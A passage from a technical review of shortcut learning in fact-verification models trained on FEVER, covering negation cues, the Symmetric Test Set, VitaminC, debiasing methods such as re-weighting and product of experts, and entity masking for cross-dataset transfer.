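This makes the rates hard to interpret. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim that a film does not have a sequel. Changing "does not have" to "does have" makes the claim true, so a verifier should switch from Refuted to Supported. If the 83% success rate for this substitution counts changed predictions, ExPred was mostly right, and the suspicious cases are the 17% in which its answer stayed the same. If the rate counts wrong answers, ExPred was wrong 83% of the time.

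Other substitutions are ambiguous for different reasons. Replacing "was incapable of" with "was nominated for" creates a claim about a new subject. The evidence may not settle that claim, and ExPred cannot answer NEI. Replacing "is only a" with "is not a" may not change the correct label. If someone is both an actor and a director, the evidence refutes both "is only an actor" and "is not an actor". Smit reports 77% success for this substitution, but ExPred had answered Refuted for every original claim containing "is not a". If success here meant a switch to Supported, ExPred must have been responding to more than the phrase.

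A clearer test removes "did not" from a claim without changing the correct label. For example, "Aristotle did not visit Athens" could become "Aristotle stayed away from Athens". A verifier should assign both claims the same label, so a changed prediction is a mistake.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this kind of test for natural language inference. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a large dataset of sentences from many kinds of text. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present.

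For each suspected cue, Ravuru and Srivastava first examined training examples that contained the cue but had a different label from the one the cue predicted. If the model gave the cue's label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, they had one language model rewrite examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and another check the rewrites. They counted a cue as a shortcut only if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the label it predicted.

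Nine of ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. BERT used cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both models were trained on the same data. A similar result for ExPred would have been much stronger evidence than its 100% confidence scores.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, scored how much each word contributed to the predictions of a BERT verifier that read FEVER's claims and evidence. They also ranked words by LMI, the measure that Schuster and colleagues used for phrases. In 10.8% of training examples, the word that contributed most was in the top 5% by LMI. In 31.4%, at least one of the three words that contributed most was in that top 5%.

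That top 5% includes stop words, negations, punctuation and numbers, and Du and colleagues don't give separate results for neutral and logical stop words. They conclude that models overuse words with high LMI. But common words tend to have high LMI and make up much of any sentence, so a word picked at random might fall in the top 5% just as often. Their other finding is more informative. The word with the highest contribution was in the claim, not the evidence, for 99.4% of Supported, 99.9% of Refuted and 83.8% of NEI examples. We would expect this from a model that relies on the wording of claims, but a model could also give a claim word a high score after comparing it with the evidence.

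### Why accuracy can stay the same without stop words

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) ran an ablation on stop words, deleting them and measuring the effect, using a corpus of 44,898 news articles. The task was to label whole articles real or fake without evidence, so it was not claim verification. The 21,417 real articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

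Verma trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the articles. Its F1 for the fake class was 98.14% without stop words and 98.28% with them, so stop words might contribute almost nothing.

Another result from the same audit shows why that doesn't follow. Each article has a subject field, with values such as "worldnews", and no value occurs in both classes. A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 100%, and one given only the title and body had an F1 of 99.35%. Judged by that 0.65-point drop, the field would seem unimportant, even though a model could rely on it entirely.

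Many words in the text could stand in for the subject field. After Verma removed the name Reuters and duplicate articles, house style still distinguished the two classes. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, while "video", "featured" and "getty", from the photo agency's name, pointed to fake ones. A model retrained without the 1,000 most predictive words still had an F1 of 92.63%. These cues were poor evidence of truth. On 1,267 short political statements from another dataset, Liar, none of the three models that Verma tested beat the 56% accuracy of always answering "real".

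A small made-up model shows how one cue can replace another. Suppose it gives each claim the score

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the claim contains "not", x₂ is 1 if it contains a second cue, and both are otherwise 0. In the training data the two cues always occur together. A model with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 relies entirely on "not". If a researcher deletes "not" and retrains, the new model can set w₂ to 1 and be just as accurate, even though the original model ignored the second cue. Equal accuracy shows that the deleted word was replaceable, not that the original model ignored it.

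Removing stop words from FEVER's claims leaves many other cues that a claim is Refuted. Removing "not" from "Aristotle did not visit Athens" leaves "did", which is unusual in a claim without negation. Removing "did" as well leaves the bare verb "visit", where a positive claim would normally have "visited". Words such as "refused", "failed" and "unable" are on neither stop-word list, so they remain. A model retrained on shortened claims could therefore still find many Refuted ones from their wording, while losing information it needs to compare them with evidence.

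In a study of US Supreme Court opinions, Dickinson removed about 18,500 words one at a time, retraining a classifier after each removal. The differences between the words' effects were too small for the experiment to measure. Removing standard lists of stop words lowered F1 in all twelve tests. Deletion also creates new word pairs, as when "Secretary of the Treasury" becomes "Secretary Treasury", so a model's score afterwards reflects the new pairs as well as the removed text.

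Deleting words only at test time leaves the model unchanged, so it can't learn to use other cues instead. But a drop in accuracy then has several possible causes. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports that deleting function words, such as articles and prepositions, lowered language models' scores on a grammar test. The drop was generally larger than when the words were masked, which hides them but keeps their positions. A verifier could similarly do worse because its input is no longer normal English. Deleting "not" can also change the correct label.

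### Which stop words act as shortcuts

The evidence that models misuse a stop word is strongest for "not". Claim-only models trained on FEVER probably use phrases such as "did not". Ravuru and Srivastava's results show that BERT can use cues for contradiction as shortcuts, but those results are for MNLI, not FEVER. Smit's results don't establish that "not" decides the answer for verifiers that read FEVER's evidence. "Yet" and "only" also occur in phrases that predict Refuted, but the evidence that verifiers misuse them is no stronger than it is for "not".

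None of these experiments shows that a verifier uses "the", "is", "a" or "and" on its own as a shortcut. They don't rule it out either, because none changed only these words in a verifier's input while keeping the correct label the same. "And it" and "There is a" would be good phrases to test first. For example, researchers could reword "There is a film called *Bullitt*" as "A film called *Bullitt* exists" and check whether the verifier's answer changes.

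## The Symmetric Test Set and training against the bias

Giving a verifier the same claim with different evidence is a more direct test than deleting words from the claim. Schuster and colleagues built the Symmetric Test Set for this, starting from claim-evidence pairs in FEVER's evaluation data.

### Building a group of four pairs

One published example starts with the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a Wikipedia sentence describing Roth as an English actor and director. For each original pair, Schuster and colleagues wrote a new claim and new evidence by hand. The new pair had to have the same label as the original but express a contrary fact, so Roth is American in both new sentences. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs:

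| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth is English | Roth is English | Supported | FEVER |
| Roth is American | Roth is American | Supported | New claim, new evidence |
| Roth is English | Roth is American | Refuted | FEVER claim, new evidence |
| Roth is American | Roth is English | Refuted | New claim, FEVER evidence |

Each claim appears once as Supported and once as Refuted, and so does each piece of evidence. Neither the claim nor the evidence alone gives any information about the label. Memorized facts don't help either. A model that has memorized that Roth is English and doesn't use the evidence gets two of the four pairs right.

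Schuster and colleagues made 239 such groups, 99 from Supported pairs and 140 from Refuted ones, for 956 pairs in total. They left out NEI because examples with that label are easy to produce. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 285 pairs, with NEI as an option, and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases.

Some of the labels are debatable. Under FEVER's guidelines, both Refuted pairs about Roth would be NEI, like "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two citizenships. Another published group pairs the claim that Stanley Williams "moved from Cuba to California when he was 15 years old" with FEVER evidence that he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. The design makes this pair Supported, but the evidence mentions neither Cuba nor an age. But given the annotators' 94% agreement, such cases are probably too rare to explain the large drops in accuracy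 below.

Only 22 of 316 claims from the Symmetric Test Set contain explicit negation words, according to *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which reuses the dataset. More often, a claim and its counterpart differ in a noun or a date, such as "founded in 1971" and "founded in 1991". A detector that looked only for negation scored 0.543 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set therefore mostly tests whether a verifier detects a changed name, date or other detail, and only occasionally whether it handles negation correctly.

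### The right baseline for the generated pairs

Schuster and colleagues tested three verifiers trained on FEVER. Two of them were ESIM, an older neural network for comparing two sentences, and NSMN, a variation on it.

| Model | FEVER development set (Supported and Refuted only) | Generated pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 points |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 points |
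| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 points |

These scores cover only the 717 "generated pairs", which exclude the 239 originals. They look only slightly better than chance when compared with the full set of 956 pairs, where a claim-only model that never answers NEI gets exactly half right. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) confirms the count of 717, listing 379 Supported and 338 Refuted pairs in the test set. Each of the 99 groups that began with a Supported pair adds one Supported and two Refuted pairs, and each of the other 140 groups adds two Supported and one Refuted. The totals are therefore 99 + 280 = 379 Supported pairs and 198 + 140 = 338 Refuted pairs.

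Leaving out the originals lowers the baseline because Schuster and colleagues drew them only from FEVER pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, so that any errors would come from the new material. A version of NSMN that read only claims but gave the same correct answers on the originals would label "Tim Roth is an English actor" Supported whatever the evidence, so it would be wrong when the new evidence refutes that claim. It would also give "Tim Roth is an American actor" the same label with either piece of evidence, which would be right for one and wrong for the other. It would therefore get one of the three generated pairs right, or 33.3%.

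The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a claim-only model answers only Supported or Refuted and labels a share a of the originals correctly, its accuracy on the generated pairs is

accuracy = (2 − a) / 3

The baseline is 50% when a is 0.5, 40% when a is 0.8 and 33.3% when a is 1. For ESIM and BERT it is probably nearer 40%, because the originals were chosen using NSMN's answers, not theirs. For comparison, RoBERTa got 79% of FEVER's Supported and Refuted claims right without evidence.

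NSMN's 58.7% is thus 25 points more than it could have scored by ignoring the evidence. A model could reach that score by comparing claim and evidence correctly for 38% of the pairs and answering from the claim alone for the rest. So NSMN did use the evidence, but not reliably. Always answering Supported would have scored 53%.

Some errors on the Symmetric Test Set come from answering NEI, which is never the correct label there, rather than from following the claim. A model that treats "did not" as a sign of Refuted would not answer NEI. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT on all three labels and got 56.0% on the test. Xu and colleagues trained BERT without NEI examples and got 72.1%. The two training sets differed in other ways too, but the 16-point gap suggests that three-label models lose many points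 by answering NEI. If so, the drop from 86% to 58% overstates how often BERT used the claim as a shortcut.

### Real and invented changes to the evidence

Two of the three generated pairs in each group contain made-up evidence. In one example, the Spanish-language network Telemundo broadcasts in English. In another, Aristotle "missed the opportunity" to join Plato's Academy. A verifier could do badly on such sentences because they may conflict with what BERT learned from Wikipedia, or because some are worded unlike anything in an encyclopedia. Separate scores for the pairs that combine a new claim with real evidence would help show whether the made-up evidence lowers performance, but Schuster and colleagues report only the overall score.

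A later dataset, VitaminC, contains both real and invented changes. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, took the real ones from Wikipedia's edit history. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed a factual change in 107,056 of them. Where possible, other annotators then wrote two claims for each confirmed change, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by the new sentence.

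One edit raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there were more than 400 cases, and the new one supports it. Pairing the claim with each sentence gives a contrast pair, two nearly identical examples with different correct labels. The annotators tried not to copy exact figures and phrases from the evidence into the claims, because otherwise supported claims would share more words with the evidence than refuted claims would.

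The real revisions produced 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence. Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER, with evidence that annotators had altered in the same way as in the Symmetric Test Set. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT, with and without VitaminC. The table gives results for the larger of the two ALBERT sizes they used.

| Test | Trained on FEVER | Trained on FEVER and VitaminC |
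|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, real revisions | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| VitaminC, invented revisions | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| FEVER | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Symmetric Test Set | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| FEVER adversarial claims | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Predictions that changed with contrasting evidence | 64.6% | 90.9% |

The FEVER-trained model did much better on invented evidence than on real evidence, so artificial evidence is not a serious obstacle in itself. The comparison isn't perfect, because real revisions often involve changing quantities and include NEI cases, whereas the invented ones start from FEVER's own claims. After training on both datasets, the gap between real and invented revisions shrank from 26 points to 5, so most of it probably came from unfamiliar kinds of claims and facts. Some oddly worded sentences in the Symmetric Test Set may still have confused the older models.

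The last row measures the use of evidence most directly, because a claim-only model would never change its prediction when the evidence changes. The smaller ALBERT changed its answer for 56% of claims after training on FEVER and 86% after training on both datasets. So with FEVER training alone, it already used evidence for more than half of the claims. For the other 44%, it may have relied on the claim alone or failed to detect a small edit.

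More training data alone does not explain the gain. Adding MNLI, the general language-inference dataset, to FEVER raised the smaller model's rate of changed predictions only to 62%. When Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay kept the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced more and more of FEVER with VitaminC, accuracy on the symmetric and adversarial tests kept rising. The symmetric result is weaker evidence, because VitaminC's invented examples were constructed in the same way as that test. The adversarial claims, which competition participants wrote to fool FEVER-trained verifiers, are a more independent check, and VitaminC raised the larger model's accuracy on them by 8 points.

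### Re-weighting the training examples

Contrast pairs are expensive to write. In 2019 Schuster and colleagues considered a large symmetric training set too costly, so they looked for a way to train on FEVER's existing claims without rewarding the telltale phrases. Their method gives each training example i an extra weight α_i, which is zero or more. The bias of a phrase w towards a label c is then the label's share of the total weight of the claims that contain w:

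bias(w, c) = Σ (1 + α_i) over claims with w and label c / Σ (1 + α_i) over all claims with w

A program chooses the weights before training by minimising

Σ_w max_c bias(w, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term is small when no phrase strongly favours any label. The second term is the overall size of the extra weights. It discourages extreme values, and λ controls how strongly. Training then multiplies each example's loss by 1 + α_i.

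For example, suppose "did not" occurs in eight Refuted claims and two Supported ones, so its bias towards Refuted is 0.8. Giving each of the two Supported claims an extra weight of 3 makes them count four times. Each label then has a total weight of 8, and the bias falls to 0.5. A model trained with these weights gains nothing on average by answering Refuted whenever it sees "did not". The method can't correct the bias of a phrase that occurs with only one label, because there are no examples with the other label to give more weight to.

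In FEVER, re-weighting reduced the Refuted share of claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%. For all ten phrases most strongly associated with Refuted, the share ended up between 30% and 35%, close to an even split among three labels. On the generated pairs, ESIM's accuracy rose by 3.4 points to 59.3% and BERT's by 3.3 points to 61.6%. Both models lost accuracy on FEVER's development set, ESIM by 4.8 points and BERT by 1.6, because the phrases predict labels there too.

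The phrases lost nearly all their predictive value, but accuracy on the generated pairs rose only slightly. Short phrases were therefore probably not the main cause of the errors, which is consistent with how rarely the test's claims contain negation. The models may also have learned longer or subtler patterns that the method did not cover.

### Training with a biased partner

A claim-only model can capture such patterns without anyone having to list them. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used one as a partner during training. The partner reads only the claim, while the main model reads the claim and the evidence. Multiplying their probabilities gives what is called a product of experts. If the partner gives label k the probability b_k and the main model gives it m_k, the combined probability is

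p_k = b_k m_k / Σ_j b_j m_j

Training adjusts the main model to reduce the cross-entropy loss of the combined prediction. After training, researchers use the main model without its partner.

The table below shows the effect on one example with two possible labels. The main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 in every row, and only the partner's probability changes. The last column shows how strongly the example pushes the main model towards the correct label. With two labels, this equals one minus the combined probability.

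| Partner's probability for the correct label | Combined probability | Loss | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14 | 1.95 | 0.86 |

The top row could be a Refuted claim with "did not". The partner already predicts the correct label, so the main model learns little from the example. The bottom row could be a Supported claim with "did not". The partner gives a wrong label high probability, so the main model has to use other information to predict the correct one, most likely the evidence. When the partner gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as if there were no partner.

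With this method, BERT's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on the Symmetric Test Set and from 86.0% to 86.5% on FEVER's development set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a simpler method, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's usual loss by (1 − b)², where b is the partner's probability for the correct label. An example that the partner labels correctly with 90% confidence counts for only 1% of its usual loss. This method raised BERT's accuracy on the Symmetric Test Set to 64.0% but lowered it on the development set by 2.9 points.

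In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues used a very small language model as the partner instead of a claim-only model. It read the full input, and they assumed it would learn mainly shortcuts. To check this, they looked at 1,000 MNLI training examples that the small model got confidently wrong. In 43% of them it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for two sentences with many words in common. A small model can thus find shortcuts that nobody has listed, including some that a claim-only partner cannot detect. For FEVER, however, *Guide the Learner* (2023) reports substantially better accuracy on the Symmetric Test Set with a claim-only partner than with a small general one.

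The method assumes that an example is less useful for training if its claim gives away the label. That is not always so. The claim may be predictable because of a phrase and still require careful comparison with the evidence. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, therefore kept every example at full weight and changed the target instead. They first trained an ordinary model, the teacher, and then trained the main model to reproduce its probabilities, after making them less certain wherever the partner did well. If the partner gives the correct label a probability of β, the teacher's probability p_j for each label becomes

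p_j^(1−β) / Σ_k p_k^(1−β)

When β is 0.9 and there are two labels, a teacher's 90% confidence in a label becomes 55%. The main model still learns which label is correct, but with less confidence. In Mendelson and Belinkov's comparison on FEVER, a version of this method scored 56.2% on the symmetric test, almost the same as untreated BERT. Their version used a partner trained on a small sample of the data, so a claim-only partner might have worked better.

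### Subtracting the claim-only prediction

Xu and colleagues left training alone and corrected the predictions afterwards. They trained one BERT on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtracted the second model's output from the first's:

corrected score = score with evidence − score from the claim alone

This method is called counterfactual debiasing because the claim-only score estimates what the verifier would have predicted without comparing the claim with the evidence.

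One example is the claim that Alabama, Florida, South Carolina and Idaho allowed the electric chair as an optional form of execution in 2014. The evidence lists Virginia instead of Idaho, and the correct label is Refuted. The model with evidence gave Supported a probability of 0.89, and the claim-only model gave it 0.98. Subtracting the claim-only model's probabilities from those of the model with evidence gives 0.89 − 0.98 = −0.09 for Supported and 0.11 − 0.02 = +0.09 for Refuted, which changes the answer from Supported to Refuted.

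With two labels, this kind of subtraction amounts to answering Supported if the evidence raised the probability of Supported and Refuted if it lowered it, regardless of the size of the change. This corrects the electrocution example, but it would also overturn some correct answers. If a claim is true, and the claim-only model gives Supported a probability of 0.98 while the model with evidence gives it 0.95, the corrected answer would be Refuted. Xu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the subtraction removes useful information about claims that contain no obvious cue.

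Their method raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test from 72.1% to 84.7%, and on the adversarial claims from 61.9% to 68.3%. It also raised accuracy from 78.1% to 90.2% on a set they call Hard, which consists of 3,317 FEVER development examples that a claim-only model labelled incorrectly. This result is much weaker evidence, because reversing the claim-only model's answers would score 100% without reading any evidence, and subtraction pushes every prediction toward the reversed answer. Their main comparison leaves out ordinary FEVER accuracy, where any harm from the subtraction would be easiest to see.

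### Comparing the remedies

The symmetric pairs can also serve as training data. Thorne and Vlachos used a later release with 1,420 pairs, half for training and half for testing. They first trained BERT on FEVER and then fine-tuned it on about 700 symmetric pairs. Its symmetric accuracy rose by 12 points, but its FEVER accuracy fell by 8, partly because the new pairs had no NEI examples. This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, they used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

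penalty = Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is a weight's value after training on FEVER, θ_i is its current value, and F_i estimates how sensitive the model's FEVER predictions are to that weight. The penalty therefore allows fine-tuning to change weights that matter little for FEVER and discourages changes to the others. Adding it recovered 3.4 of the 8 points but lowered the symmetric test score by 2 points.

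| Study and model | Training or correction | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, ESIM | None | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| | Re-weighting | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| Schuster and colleagues, BERT | None | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| | Re-weighting | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, BERT | None | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| | Debiased focal loss | 83.1% | 64.0% |
| | Product of experts | 86.5% | 66.3% |
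| Thorne and Vlachos, BERT | None | 86.9% | 74.8% |
| | Symmetric pairs mixed into FEVER | 86.9% | 79.2% |
| | Fine-tuning on symmetric pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% |
| | Fine-tuning with the penalty | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, larger ALBERT | None | 96.5% | 87.1% |
| | VitaminC added to FEVER | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, BERT | None | Not given | 72.1% |
| | Re-weighting | Not given | 73.4% |
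| | Product of experts | Not given | 76.4% |
| | Subtraction | Not given | 84.7% |

Only rows from the same study and model are comparable. BERT without debiasing scores from 56% to 75% on the symmetric test, a wider range than most of the gains, because the studies differ in test version and in whether they train with NEI. They also use different selections of FEVER examples for the ordinary scores. CrossAug, which automatically writes contrasting claims and evidence for training, scored 78.9% in Xu and colleagues' comparison and 68.9% in *IBADR* (2023).

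In the best comparison within one study, by Xu and colleagues, re-weighting gained 1.3 points, product of experts 4.3 and subtraction 12.7. Later variants of product of experts have made modest progress. *Guide the Learner* adjusts the method according to how similarly the two models weigh each word, and gains nearly 2 points on the symmetric test. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) trains a separate partner model for each label and reports 68.1% on the symmetric test and 85.6% on ordinary FEVER. Comparisons are still difficult. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) surveyed tests that alter claims to mislead verifiers and found that the field still lacked standard models and measures for these tests.

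### Better use of evidence or less trust in phrases?

Utama and colleagues asked whether these methods improve a model's understanding or simply bias it in another direction. The symmetric score alone cannot settle this, because of the way the generated pairs were chosen. Consider a rule that always gives the opposite of a claim-only model's answer. It is right wherever that model is wrong, so its accuracy on the generated pairs is

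1 − (2 − a) / 3 = (1 + a) / 3

This is 60% if the claim-only model gets 80% of the originals right, and 67% if it gets all of them right. A model could match the 61.6% from re-weighting, or even the 66.3% from product of experts, without reading any evidence. The same rule would get only 50% on all 956 pairs, so including the originals would prevent this.

Ordinary accuracy helps to distinguish the two explanations. A model that had learned to reverse the usual cues would do very badly on FEVER's development set, where the cues still work. Product of experts left BERT's accuracy there intact, so BERT cannot have been reversing them. If it relied on them less, it must have found the labels some other way, most likely from the evidence. Adding VitaminC to the training data also left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and many more predictions changed when the evidence changed. This result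 is the strongest support among these studies for the claim that training can make a verifier use evidence more.

The case for re-weighting is weaker. BERT gained 3.3 points on the generated pairs and lost 1.6 on ordinary data, and ESIM lost more than it gained. Relying less on familiar phrases would be enough to explain both results. Subtraction scored well above the 67% that reversed cues could produce, so the corrected predictions must depend on evidence. But untreated BERT also exceeded 67% in that study, and subtraction doesn't change how either model processes its input. It may only make better use of what the model with evidence had already learned.

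Mendelson and Belinkov trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's internal representation of a claim and its evidence whether the claim contained a negation word. They used a compression score, which is higher when this information is easier to extract. BERT scored 1.64 before fine-tuning and 2.97 after ordinary training on FEVER. All seven models trained against the bias scored higher, between 3.00 and 3.31, and also did at least slightly better on the symmetric test.

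So BERT still encoded information about negation after training with these methods. A verifier needs this information, so keeping it is not necessarily a failure. A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not how the model uses it. Several of the differences were also small compared with the variation between training runs, and the correlation between gains on the Symmetric Test Set and compression was only 0.29 across the seven models.

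A stricter score would give credit for a claim only if the verifier labels it correctly with both pieces of evidence. Any rule based on the claim alone, reversed or not, would then score zero. Each new claim appears twice among the 717 generated pairs, so researchers could calculate this score for those claims from existing predictions.

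## Replacing entity names between FEVER and the Fake News Challenge

Contrast pairs test whether a verifier responds to evidence, but they don't show what it has learned about particular names. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, studied this by hiding names during training and testing. They had noticed that 31 of the 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author" had the same label. A model could learn to give that label whenever the phrase appeared, which would not help it with claims about science or entertainment.

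The count is only an illustration. Suntwal and colleagues don't say which label it was. If it was Supported, we would expect about 19 of the 34 statements to have it by chance, because 55% of FEVER's training claims do. Thirty-four statements are also too few to affect a model's accuracy much. The main evidence comes from training a model on one dataset and testing it on another.

### Two datasets with different labels

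The second dataset came from the Fake News Challenge (FNC), a 2017 competition in which systems classified whether a news article agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a side, or was unrelated. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, report that 72.8% of the dataset's 75,385 headline-article pairs are unrelated and only 2.0% disagree. The organisers made the unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics.

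Suntwal and colleagues used decomposable attention, the model from FEVER's baseline system. For each word in the claim, the model scores every word in the evidence, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The model compares the claim word with the weighted mix of evidence words. It then does the same for each evidence word against the claim, and adds up the comparisons to choose a label.

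To test a FEVER-trained model on the Fake News Challenge (FNC), FEVER's Supported label became "agree" and Refuted became "disagree". Not Enough Info (NEI) claims became "discuss" if their evidence came from the closest Wikipedia page, and "unrelated" if it was a random sentence. To test an FNC-trained model on FEVER, "discuss" and "unrelated" were merged into NEI.

Relabelling FEVER gave the two datasets the same labels but not in the same proportions. *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues, 2020) reports that 55% of the relabelled FEVER examples were "agree" and 20% were "unrelated". In FNC, 7% are "agree" and 73% are "unrelated". A model trained on one dataset and tested on the other could therefore do badly even if both contained the same names.

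### What the attention weights show

To see which words might be causing errors, Suntwal and colleagues trained one model on FEVER and another on FNC, and ran both on held-out FEVER claims. They kept the claims that the FEVER model got right and the FNC model got wrong. In the evidence for those claims, they selected words that ranked in the top three by attention in the FNC model but not in the FEVER model. Most were nouns or parts of noun phrases, and 43.10% of the noun phrases were named entities.

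This figure has no baseline. Wikipedia sentences contain many names, so a randomly chosen noun phrase might be a name just as often. The analysis also leaves out every claim that the FNC model got right, and the model may have attended to names just as much in those. A model that verifies claims properly should also attend to names, because it has to match them between the claim and the evidence.

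Attention weights are a disputed measure of importance. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that they often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output. It also found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", which found that these alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't establish that a highly weighted name caused an error.

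Panenghat and colleagues give examples of the problem. For "Trump fired Comey over mishandling of Clinton emails", the model trained on unmasked text answered "agree", but the correct label was "disagree". It attended most to "fired" and "Clinton", and 63% of the examples mentioning Clinton had the label "agree". In another error, about Argentina's president, the three most attended words were "Argentina" and two instances of "n't", so the negation could have caused the error as easily as the name.

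### Four ways to hide a name

Suntwal and colleagues compared four methods. The table shows them on a claim about Singapore Airlines and the end of its evidence.

| Method | Claim | End of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines |
| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on with |
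| Plain labels | With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on date with organization |
| Labels with identifiers | With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on date-e2 with organization-c1 |
| Identifiers and meaning tags | With organization-c1, the artifact-c1 motion-c1 commercial act-c1. | motion-c1 commercial act-c1 on date-e4 date-e5 date-e6 with organization-c1 |

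A program called CoreNLP found the names, dates and numbers. In the fourth row, "organization-c1" stands for the first organisation in the claim, and the same tag replaces that name in the evidence. Tags with an "e" stand for names that occur only in the evidence. The last method also replaces other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories of meaning, such as "motion" for "entered".

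The identifiers preserve differences between names that plain labels remove. Paul, Sharp and Surdeanu (2018), in *A Mostly Unlexicalized Model For Recognizing Textual Entailment*, discuss a FEVER claim that Christopher Nolan wrote and directed the film *Vedam*. The evidence names Radhakrishna Jagarlamudi instead. Plain labels replace both names with "person", so the evidence seems to support the claim. Identifiers replace them with "person-c1" in the claim and "person-e1" in the evidence, which shows that the names differ.

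Many false claims differ from a true claim only in the name of one entity. *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation* (2021) describes a method that creates such claims automatically by replacing the correct answer to a question with another entity of the same type. Replacing entity names with plain type labels could make the false claim identical to the true one.

### Matching names and knowing names

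The next table combines the results from Suntwal et al. and Panenghat et al. The arrows point from the training dataset to the test dataset.

| Method | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER | FEVER → FEVER | FNC → FNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 48.86% | 41.16% | 83.43% | 68.99% |
| Deletion | 40.23% | 33.33% | 75.34% | 66.45% |
| Plain labels | 46.27% | 35.72% | 76.23% | 69.40% |
| Labels with identifiers | 53.59% | 46.47% | 82.31% | 65.85% |
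| Identifiers and meaning tags | 46.71% | 51.77% | 75.26% | 45.51% |

In these figures, only labels with identifiers improved transfer in both directions, which contradicts Suntwal and colleagues' statement that all their masking methods improved transfer between datasets. Plain labels lowered the score by 2.6 points when models trained on FEVER were tested on FNC, and by 5.4 points in the other direction. Meaning tags gave the best result from FNC to FEVER but did worse than unmasked text from FEVER to FNC.

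Subtracting one row from another gives a rough estimate of what each kind of information contributes:

| Information added | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER | FEVER → FEVER | FNC → FNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of entity (plain labels minus deletion) | +6.0 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +3.0 |
| Which names match (identifiers minus plain labels) | +7.3 | +10.8 | +6.1 | −3.6 |
| The names themselves (unmasked minus identifiers) | −4.7 | −5.3 | +1.1 | +3.1 |

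Information about which names match helped in three of the four tests. The names themselves helped a little within each dataset but hurt across datasets, as expected if models use them as a shortcut. On FEVER, a model given no names was only 1.1 points less accurate than one given names, so the names' types and matches seem to provide most of what names contribute to accuracy there. However, the masked model could still use phrases such as "did not", which masking leaves in place.

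The drops in performance across datasets don't prove that models learned to link particular names with labels. A link between Tim Rice and NEI can directly hurt performance on FNC only if Tim Rice, or someone the model represents similarly, appears there. Masking also makes the two datasets more alike by replacing thousands of names with a small set of tags. That could improve transfer even if the unmasked model had learned no such links.

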